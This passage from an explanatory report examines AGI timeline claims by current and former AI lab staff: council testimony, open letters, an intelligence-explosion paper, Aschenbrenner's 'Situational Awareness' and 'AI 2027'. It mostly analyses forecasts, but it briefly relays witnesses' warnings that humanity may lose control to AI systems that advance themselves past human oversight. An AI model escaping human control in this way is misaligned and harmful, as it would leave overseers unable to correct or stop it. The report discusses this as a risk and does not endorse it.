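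Five days later, on 5 October, the New York City Council heard from three former lab researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in September, attended in person, and Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, was trying to pass a package of AI bills and had asked Coxon to come, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Lawmakers who want new rules have a reason to invite people who are worried about AI, so the witnesses at such hearings are a poor guide to what most lab staff think.

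Coxon said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. His statement had no date, while Saunders's prepared line had one but no probability. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports that Coxon had quit over concerns that AI "could lead to human extinction by the end of the decade". That date applies to something that could happen, and "more likely than not" applies only to losing control, so the two statements together don't mean that Coxon thinks humanity will probably be extinct by 2030. Turner also gave no date when he warned that "we are racing to build and grow our own adversary", as Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

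Menin also asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied, "I don't know", and said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear at the previous week's Senate hearing. Lawmakers who wanted numerical estimates that autumn had to rely on people who no longer had access to the companies' latest systems.

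## Open letters and joint statements by lab staff

An open letter can show how many insiders share a view, which one witness's Senate testimony can't do, but it allows no follow-up questions about what the signers mean by AGI or how sure they are. Between June 2024 and September 2026, current and former lab staff signed four relevant documents: two letters about whistleblowers and regulation, a petition about slowing down AI research, and a paper on AI systems that improve themselves. Only the paper gives a calendar date, which comes from public data.

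### "A Right to Warn" and the date in the newspaper

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. The other two came from Google DeepMind, where one still worked. Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Hinton and two other well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter but did not sign it.

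The signatories wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and can't do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely various harms are. Only the first bears much on when AGI will arrive, and it could justify a later date as easily as an earlier one.

They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies will not forbid criticism of their handling of risks, or punish critics through their financial stake in the company.
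- Staff will have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.
- Staff may raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These commitments would help an employee who had seen something dangerous, but they would be much less useful to an outsider trying to forecast when AGI will arrive, because a company could accept all four and still treat an unreleased model's test results as a trade secret.

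The letter contains no timeline and never mentions AGI. According to VentureBeat, the New York Times was first to publicise the letter, and in its article Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, put a 50% chance on AGI by 2027. His median was three years away, about 20 years earlier than that of the AI researchers surveyed a few months before. Readers of the article could easily have taken 2027 for the whole group's view, but the other 12 signatories had not put their names to any such forecast.

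Other coverage that day left out the 2027 date. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, a Washington Post report by Verma and Tiku, quoted Kokotajlo as saying that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", but included no forecast. VentureBeat covered his posts about resigning and giving up his equity, also without a forecast.

Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote a second letter in August 2024, addressed to California's governor and legislative leaders. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* supported SB 1047, a state bill that would have required AI developers to publish safety plans and protected employees who reported serious dangers. The letter said that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built" and gave no date for when they might be. The closest it came to a timeline was quoting Anthropic's worry that Congress would not act "in the necessary window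 of time", but it did not specify the window's length.

Less than four weeks later, Saunders told senators he saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophically dangerous AI within about three years. Kokotajlo had given AGI a 50% chance over nearly the same period. The events aren't quite the same and Saunders's figure was a minimum, so their views may have differed less than their numbers did. The two men had left the same company in the same year and signed the same two letters, but readers could not have inferred either man's probability from the letters.

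### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest staff statement appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprinted much of the text, the newsletter writer thezvi stressed that the signatories were asking to prepare ways of slowing down, not to slow down immediately.

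The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. On launch day, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic accounted for 533 signatures, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The remaining 18 came from smaller labs and other technology companies.

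Nearly all of these people were current staff, so the statement partly makes up for the usual silence of people who stay in their jobs. Some had moved from one lab to another, such as John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The statement is less useful for estimating what share of current employees are worried, because nobody outside the companies knows how many saw it and declined to sign. The signatories also include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer, who may know little more about research progress than an attentive outsider.

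Signing took much less courage than it had in 2024. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Under a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, compared with nearly half for *A Right to Warn*. An employee who signs what her chief executive has already signed risks little and may feel pressure to join in, so a thousand signatures collected this way are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

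It is harder to say whether the companies stood to gain or lose by making this statement. They were asking for tools that a government might use to slow their own products, which suggests that the concern was real. But a company would also like its investors to hear that it may be close to automating research.

On timing, the statement claims that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This wording is cautious, since it reports only what companies believe, "could be" weakens it further, and "close" might mean one year or five. Nine days after the launch, the policy report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) restated the claim as "Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI R&D", which drops both "believe" and "could be" and adds "fully". A signatory who expects AI to do most of a researcher's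 work soon, but to need people for the hardest parts for another decade, could accept the original sentence and reject the new one.

By launch day, 70 of the signatories had also left public comments, and their views differed widely. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta, expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, plausible within two years. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but thought it could become so over the next couple of years. A data scientist at Meta considered good outcomes the most likely. Jacob Coxon signed while still at Anthropic, about ten weeks before his warning to the New York City Council.

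An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself past human control "in two years or four". If accurate, this is valuable because outsiders have few other ways to learn what lab staff say to each other. It also sounds much more urgent than the 10 or 20 years Toner had heard from many insiders by 2024. However, readers can't tell whether the writer works with a team of researchers or a handful of like-minded friends. Losing control of self-improving AI is also a different event from reaching AGI.

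Signers did not have to agree with any of these comments. People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 can all want a way to slow down in an emergency, and the more signatures campaigners seek, the more of these disagreements they have to leave out of the text. The statement is good evidence that over a thousand lab employees thought preparations should start, but not that any particular one of them had a short timeline.

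### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published two months later by a smaller group, is closer to a forecast. It argues that governments should prepare for the possibility that AI automates AI research, which then speeds up sharply. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Most of the others are academics or work at policy institutes.

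The authors give the date in one sentence, writing that "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. They explain the basis in an endnote. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon of the best models initially doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. The authors extend the faster trend.

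A simple example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose that in September 2026 the best AI system can do tasks that take a person one working day. Mid-2028 is 21 months away. If the time horizon doubles every three months, it doubles seven times by then, and the system reaches tasks of 128 working days, or about six months of work. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles only three times, and the system reaches tasks of eight working days. On the slower trend, the system would not reach six-month tasks until late 2030.

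Even on the faster trend, a system that finishes half of its six-month projects has not really automated them, because someone still has to check which ones succeeded and redo the rest. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models that do well on benchmarks may not make people more productive at work. They also report that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, failed some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

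The paper also contains a more dramatic figure, a year's worth of progress in about five weeks. This figure has no calendar date because it applies some time after AI has taken over all of AI research, and the paper gives no firm year for that. From then on, two forces would compete. Better software means more and better automated researchers, who speed up progress, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The ratio of the first force to the second is called *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1.

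The estimates come from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI. On average, the first force has a strength of 1.40 and the second 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. The growth rate is proportional to software quality raised to the power of 0.39, the difference between the two strengths. Each time software quality doubles, progress becomes about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

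The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Their 90% ranges extend below 1 in two of the three subfields, and one goes as low as 0.38, at which progress would slow even if every researcher were automated. The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data, which Chan and colleagues discuss in the main text along with tasks that resist automation and training runs that can take three months or more. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. In an Axios report, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) relayed their caution that the explosion is far from certain, but also said that self-improving models "will create" one.

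*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is worded more confidently in its abstract than in its summary on the website of GovAI, the institute where Chan works. According to the abstract, AI is on course to take over most AI research and development within a few years, and perhaps all of it. According to the summary, "some experts think" that full automation could come within that time. Such differences are unsurprising in a paper with 22 authors, and neither sentence shows what Hinton or Pachocki personally expects.

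The paper is also not independent confirmation of what former insiders had already said. The endnote explaining the 2028 extrapolation cites *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Hinton and Bengio had endorsed *A Right to Warn*, and Pachocki and Clark had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Dawn Song had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" as a vice president at Meta, and Ben Bariach as a Microsoft employee, although the paper lists only their university affiliations.

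### Whether confidentiality explains what is missing

*A Right to Warn* states that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". If so, a general warning may be the most that insiders can safely offer, and it seems unfair to fault the letter for containing no dates or evidence.

The letter probably left out dates for AGI because it was about the right to speak. An argument over 2027 would have distracted from that and perhaps put off some signatories. Confidentiality doesn't explain the omission, because a personal opinion about when AGI will arrive isn't a trade secret, and Kokotajlo gave his to a newspaper on the day the letter came out. The group could have agreed on one definition of AGI, asked each signatory to estimate anonymously the probability of AGI by 2027, and printed all 13 answers. That would have protected the four people still at OpenAI and told outsiders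 far more about insiders' timelines.

Confidentiality better explains the missing evidence, but former staff have still made some specific allegations. In their SB 1047 letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures, and that the company had suffered a major security breach. They linked most of their allegations to press reports, and for the India claim they cited the New York Times article of 4 June, for which Kokotajlo had given an interview. An insider willing to take the risk can apparently get an incident into the newspapers and then cite the coverage. But these allegations concerned the company's conduct, and none helps to estimate when AGI will arrive.

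Perhaps the agreements cover results about unreleased models more strictly than they cover misconduct, or perhaps no single result would settle the question. The September paper is a partial test. Pachocki and Clark hold senior positions at companies that publish figures about their own research when they choose to, so they were much better placed than a former employee to get private data released. The paper says that much of the data needed to judge an intelligence explosion exists only inside the companies, yet its 2028 extrapolation uses METR's public measurements. This is some evidence against a decisive secret that only insiders know, but it is not very strong, because a company might have commercial reasons to keep such a secret out of a paper its own staff co-wrote.

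The companies had already published the most informative inside figures in the paper. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form. The companies would still be measuring themselves unless outside auditors checked the numbers, but outsiders could learn more about timelines from a few years of these reports than from more signatures on open letters.

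## Extrapolating trends: Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) extended several public trends and arrived at 2027 for AGI. Two years later, Chan and colleagues extended one to mid-2028. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says it was for seeking outside feedback on a safety document, which the company saw as a leak. He published the 165-page essay that June and founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, in September. Fortune (2025) compares the essay's purpose to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which warned American leaders about the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner wanted to rouse governments and investors, so the essay is partly advocacy, but its forecast rests on a sum that any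 reader can redo, unlike most forecasts by former insiders.

### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about three. In the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts the OOMs between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (March 2023). He then estimates how many more to expect by the end of 2027.

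He starts with physical compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Compute grew about twice as fast as the long-run trend of 0.5 OOM a year because GPT-2 was a small experiment that OpenAI could scale up quickly. He expects growth to follow the long-run trend over the next four years, adding 2 OOMs. He calls this "very likely", since it needs a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls 3 OOMs, which would need a cluster costing $100 billion or more, only "plausible".

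Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same performance from less computation. If a new training method needs a tenth of the computation, a company that uses it gains one OOM of "effective compute" without buying more chips. The best data come from image recognition, where researchers improved efficiency by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch's estimate for language models is similar but less certain. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and expects 1 to 3 more by the end of 2027.

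| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at trend rates | Aschenbrenner's range to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 4 | 3 to 6 |

The range of 3 to 6 OOMs comes from adding the two low figures and then the two high ones. Aschenbrenner's best guess is about 5, a 100,000-fold increase, although four years at trend rates give only 4. He doesn't explain the difference. He may have assumed the more expensive cluster, or he may have counted nearly five years of growth, the time from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

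The extra OOM matters because Aschenbrenner concludes that the world should expect another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Five OOMs would be about that large, but four would be less than even the low estimate for the earlier jump.

### From the sum to a researcher's job

The sum gives the size of the increase in effective compute, but not what the resulting models will be able to do. To estimate that, Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2, which could barely string a few sentences together, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which wrote working code and did well in school-leaving exams, to a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs in their own fields.

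The third part of Aschenbrenner's argument is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Without such changes, a model that knows as much as an expert may still be useless as a colleague. For example, models became much better at mathematics when users had them write out their working before answering, a gain he equates to more than a tenfold increase in compute. On a set of practical tasks from METR, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in its raw form and nearly 40% after further training and better tools. He leaves unhobbling out of the sum because nobody knows how to put all these gains on one scale.

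The unhobbling gain Aschenbrenner hoped for most was longer thinking. He wrote that models in mid-2024 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). At a human pace of about 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens is a few minutes of thought, and a million is about a month of full-time work. He cites an experiment on the board game Hex in which 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models worked the same way, which is far from certain, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training.

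Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could "fully automate my or my friends' job", meaning the job of an AI researcher or engineer. This is much narrower than the definition in OpenAI's charter. He also writes that the systems he expects by 2027 will be able to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. But an AI system might design and test new models very well and still be a poor lawyer, so it could easily meet his definition without being able to do all those jobs.

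Aschenbrenner gives no probability for either forecast. He writes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" and later that "we are on course" for it, but immediately adds that "the error bars are large". He also sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls. He comes closest to giving a distribution in an addendum, where he says that the single most likely year for AGI is around the late 2020s and that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

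The addendum explains why Aschenbrenner favours this decade for AGI. He used to spread his uncertainty over many years, but now thinks he should spread it over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, because nobody knows how many OOMs AGI will require. He argues that companies are getting through OOMs very fast now but can't keep this up, because trillion-dollar clusters would be close to the limit of what anyone can afford, and chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once.

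This reasoning supports an early mode much better than an early median. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will take between 1 and 20 OOMs beyond GPT-4 and considers each number equally likely, at 5%. If companies add one OOM a year from 2024 to 2031, each of those years has a 5% chance of bringing AGI. If the pace then drops to one OOM every four years, each later year has a chance of just over 1%. The most likely years are all before 2032, as Aschenbrenner says. But the forecaster gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and her median is 2039.

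### From AGI to superintelligence

The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that AI systems able to do AI research would soon produce systems far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner expects companies to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, enough to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. He claims only that research would go about ten times faster, not hundreds of thousands of times. At 0.5 OOM a year, ten years of algorithmic progress is 5 OOMs, so automated researchers could deliver another jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4 within a year.

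Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of computing power for experiments the most serious obstacle. Automated researchers would have no more chips to test their ideas on than human researchers would, and most might end up waiting for results. His friend James Bradbury asked him why, if more researchers speed up progress so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the best models. Bradbury's answer was that academics lack computing power.

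Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most academics worked on other topics, and that they lack the practical knowledge labs have built up. He also thinks automated researchers would waste much less compute, because they could check every line of code before running anything and learn from every earlier experiment. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. If so, this would account for much of the tenfold speed-up, but it is an informal estimate from people he knew.

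Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner calculates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient over four years while research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. The next hundredfold gain would then need ten times the research effort, but the previous gain would provide a hundred times as many automated researchers. This makes *r* about 2 on Chan and colleagues' scale, compared with their figure of about 1.4.

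The calculation is probably too favourable, because it attributes all of the progress to researchers. On Aschenbrenner's own trend, the compute used in training also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and some of the discoveries surely depended on it. The supply of chips would not grow that much during the year he describes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, as he does, that companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that better software could arrive quickly because nobody has to manufacture it. That is true of the software, but the experiments needed to develop it still require hardware.

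Partial automation would also help much less than full automation. If AI did 70% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepts this and offers a slower schedule, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least three times a year later, and ten times or more by 2028 or 2029. For a crude comparison, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research with little supervision in August 2026. If that work had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, since AI helps with the other 74% too, or lower, since AI work takes time and people have to review it.

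### What he took from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner says in a note to the introduction that the essay draws on "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip" (SF is San Francisco). The sources in the text are largely consistent with this. His compute figures come from Epoch, his efficiency figures come from published research and the prices companies charge for their models, and most of his examples of unhobbling come from public papers. He notes that efficiency is hard to measure for the newest models because labs don't publish their data. He had left one of those labs two months before the essay came out, so he may well have known better numbers that he couldn't use.

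The gossip matters most where public data are lacking. On whether labs will run short of training text, Aschenbrenner reports that insiders "seem to be very bullish", quotes a podcast remark by Dario Amodei, and says that labs are rumoured to be betting heavily on new methods. He gives no results because they are secret. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful "synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations", which seems a fair description of these passages. Much like Toner's testimony to the Senate, the passages are evidence of what people at the labs believed.

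Aschenbrenner's old job may have given him an advantage with one forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long blog post that checks the essay's predictions, praises him for anticipating models that think for longer before they answer. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, three months after the essay appeared, but the company was presumably working on it while Aschenbrenner was still there. He supported the idea with published research on games, so readers in June 2024 could follow his argument but could not tell whether he also knew that the approach was working.

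### Checking the inputs

Later estimates support his figure for physical compute. Epoch estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. This is a 25-fold increase (1.4 OOMs) in the two years and four months between the two releases, or 0.6 OOM a year. OpenAI says it finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, and counting from then lowers the rate to about 0.5.

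Reaching 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above GPT-4 by the end of 2027 would take a model trained with four times the compute of Grok 4, and reaching 3 OOMs would take 40 times. If the training compute of the largest model grows by 0.5 OOM a year from July 2025, it would be about 2.6 OOMs above GPT-4's at the end of 2027, which is within Aschenbrenner's range.

This check has two weaknesses. Grok 4 is a single model from a company that was spending heavily to catch up, and other developers may have scaled more slowly. There are also no comparable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers don't disclose how much compute they used. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author says is partly AI-written, rates the pace of scaling "on track", but it takes this rating from a June 2025 audit. The scorecard also reports that investment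 in AI has run ahead of Aschenbrenner's projections, which is more recent but indirect evidence of scaling, since companies usually use the chips they buy.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Epoch's work on language models found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could plausibly be 5 to 14 months, or about 0.25 to 0.7 OOM a year. Adding up the savings from techniques published since GPT-4 gives 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how much they overlap when a lab combines them. Prices suggest faster progress. Aschenbrenner notes that the cost of scoring about 50% on a test of competition mathematics fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years, which is at least 1.5 OOMs a year. However, this is the cost of running a model rather than training one, and it covers a single test.

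The two trends also aren't fully independent. One of the best-known efficiency gains came from Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on. Aschenbrenner estimates the gain at a factor of three for a model the size of GPT-3, and more for larger ones. If other improvements also help larger models more, measured algorithmic progress would slow whenever companies stopped building bigger models.

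Compute is growing by 0.5 to 0.6 OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.2 to 0.8, which adds up to between 3.3 and 6.7 OOMs from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's range has therefore held up well, partly because it is so wide. The updated range runs from a 2,000-fold increase in effective compute to a more than 4-million-fold increase.

### Benchmarks and jobs

The essay relies heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. Critics object that answering exam questions is a small part of most jobs. A researcher also has to choose a problem, notice when a result looks wrong, and keep track of a project for months. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would soon master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best model then scored about 60%. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored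 94.3%. Laboratories still employ scientists even though that score is above the roughly 80% that Aschenbrenner gives for people with PhDs in the relevant subjects.

Aschenbrenner replies that unhobbling closes this gap. In 2024 he complained that models didn't reason before answering, couldn't use a computer and couldn't work on a problem for a day. By autumn 2026 agents could do all of these to some extent, which weakens the objection, especially for programming. The objection still applies to a researcher's job as a whole, as GPT-6's failures at debugging suggest. Models also lack the long-term memory that lets a new employee improve over months, and Aschenbrenner listed this among the problems to solve.

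The verdict at the end of 2027 will depend on how strictly people read "automate". Under the scorecard's planned test, the AGI prediction is wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. Anthropic's 26% might already meet that standard. But Aschenbrenner wrote "fully", and nothing public suggests that any system is close to full automation.

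### The supply of text

Aschenbrenner took the shortage of training data seriously. According to the Chinchilla study, a company that increases its training compute should increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, so a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. By his figures, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and a widely used archive of the public web holds about 30 trillion once duplicates are removed. A model with a hundred times Llama 3's compute would need 150 trillion tokens, so it would have to train on the whole archive five times. With a thousand times the compute, it would have to do so about 16 times, and he cites research showing that by then further repetition teaches a model almost nothing.

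He guessed that labs would find a way around this by letting models practise as well as read. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. The reasoning models that followed o1 learn in a similar way, by attempting problems and being rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming since 2024, so the lack of new text has not stopped progress in those areas.

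But practice requires a way to tell success from failure, and most work has no automatic grader like the one at the programming olympiad. It is still unclear how well skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. This uncertainty matters more for the claim about all remote jobs than for the claim about AI engineers, who spend much of their time writing code.

### The schoolchild scale

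The comparison with schoolchildren has held up less well. Nobody has measured models on a scale from preschooler to PhD, and it isn't clear that one could exist. GPT-2 wrote more grammatical English than any four-year-old, but it couldn't learn a new game by watching it once, as a four-year-old can. GPT-4 scored higher than most students on exams but couldn't have done the summer jobs those students do.

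The age scale gives strange results if taken literally. If 4.5 to 6 OOMs took AI from the level of a person aged about 4 to one aged about 17, each OOM added two to three years, and five more would take it to about 30. There is no reason to think that later OOMs add as many years as earlier ones, or that becoming an expert only requires maturing further.

Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "highly imperfect" and offers it as an illustration, but his forecast depends on it. Researchers have found reliable laws that relate compute to how well a model predicts text, and often to its test scores, but no such law relates compute to the ability to do a job. Without the comparison, his calculation shows that models in 2027 will have had far more effective compute than GPT-4, but not whether that is enough for AGI. He also argues that models are hobbled, so when GPT-4 fails at something a high-school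 student finds easy, he can say that it has the intelligence and something else is holding it back. This has sometimes turned out to be true, but it means that failures hardly ever count against him.

METR's time horizon is a better yardstick than the school scale because it comes from timed tasks. It is also evidence of rapid progress, so someone who rejects the school scale doesn't have to reject short timelines. But it measures what models can do directly, so a forecaster who uses it is extrapolating a different trend from the one in the essay.

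### Lines that bend

A final objection is that trends end. A straight line on a graph of OOMs means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, which can't continue forever. Aschenbrenner agrees, and expects progress through the OOMs to become several times slower after the early 2030s. But his forecast for 2027 needed the trends to hold for only three and a half more years. Those in compute and investment have held well past the halfway point of that period, so this objection to his date is much weaker than it looked in 2024.

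The rising cost of compute is a serious problem for anyone who would simply move the date back if 2027 passes without AGI. At constant prices, each additional order of magnitude of compute costs ten times as much, so the step after a trillion-dollar cluster would cost ten trillion dollars, about a third of the yearly output of the United States. Aschenbrenner writes that if the current build-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out". By his reasoning, a forecaster who sees no AGI by 2034 should expect to wait decades rather than another three years.

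## Scenario and simulation: Daniel Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo's best-known forecast is for the same year as Aschenbrenner's, but it has stated probabilities, a simulation with public code, and a long series of revisions. Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. On 3 April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years, with separate forecasting papers to support its dates.

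Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021 that stopped at 2026. His co-authors on "AI 2027" were Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo is the only one of the five whose biography in the scenario mentions a job at a frontier lab.

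The first half of "AI 2027" follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI speeds up research on algorithms by 50%. By January 2027 a newer model has tripled the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it. AI takes over coding in March, and by the end of the year it outperforms humans at everything. The story then has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

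"AI 2027" is much less certain about 2027 than about 2025 and 2026, because 2027 is when AI starts to speed up its own development in the scenario. It says the changes it describes for that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors tried to choose the most likely answer on the main questions, such as timelines and government involvement, then filled in many details they knew were unlikely. If a story has ten independent details, each 70% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only about 3%. A wrong detail, such as the month of the theft, is therefore weak evidence against the authors' timelines.

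### The title and the medians

The authors' median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027, the single year they thought most likely. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians at publication of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, but none for Larsen, Dean or Alexander. The team defines AGI as AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, a much higher bar than Aschenbrenner's automated AI researcher.

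Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of a forecasting model that Lifland was building with another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic. The finished scenario's timeline was therefore about a year earlier than its lead author's median and four years earlier than Lifland's.

Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI seems to explain little of why he expects AGI so early. Before he joined, his median forecast had already moved from 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2029 in August 2021, though the first two figures are rough reconstructions from his answers on a forecasting site. He joined OpenAI in 2022, and by December of that year his median was 2027. Inside knowledge can therefore account for at most two years of the change, and perhaps less, since the release of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier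 may also have influenced him. Seeing the company's work may still have made him more confident in a view he already held.

### From time horizons to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model that changed Kokotajlo's mind. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does all the coding tasks of an AI company's best engineer 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers on 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers writing and running experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth doing.

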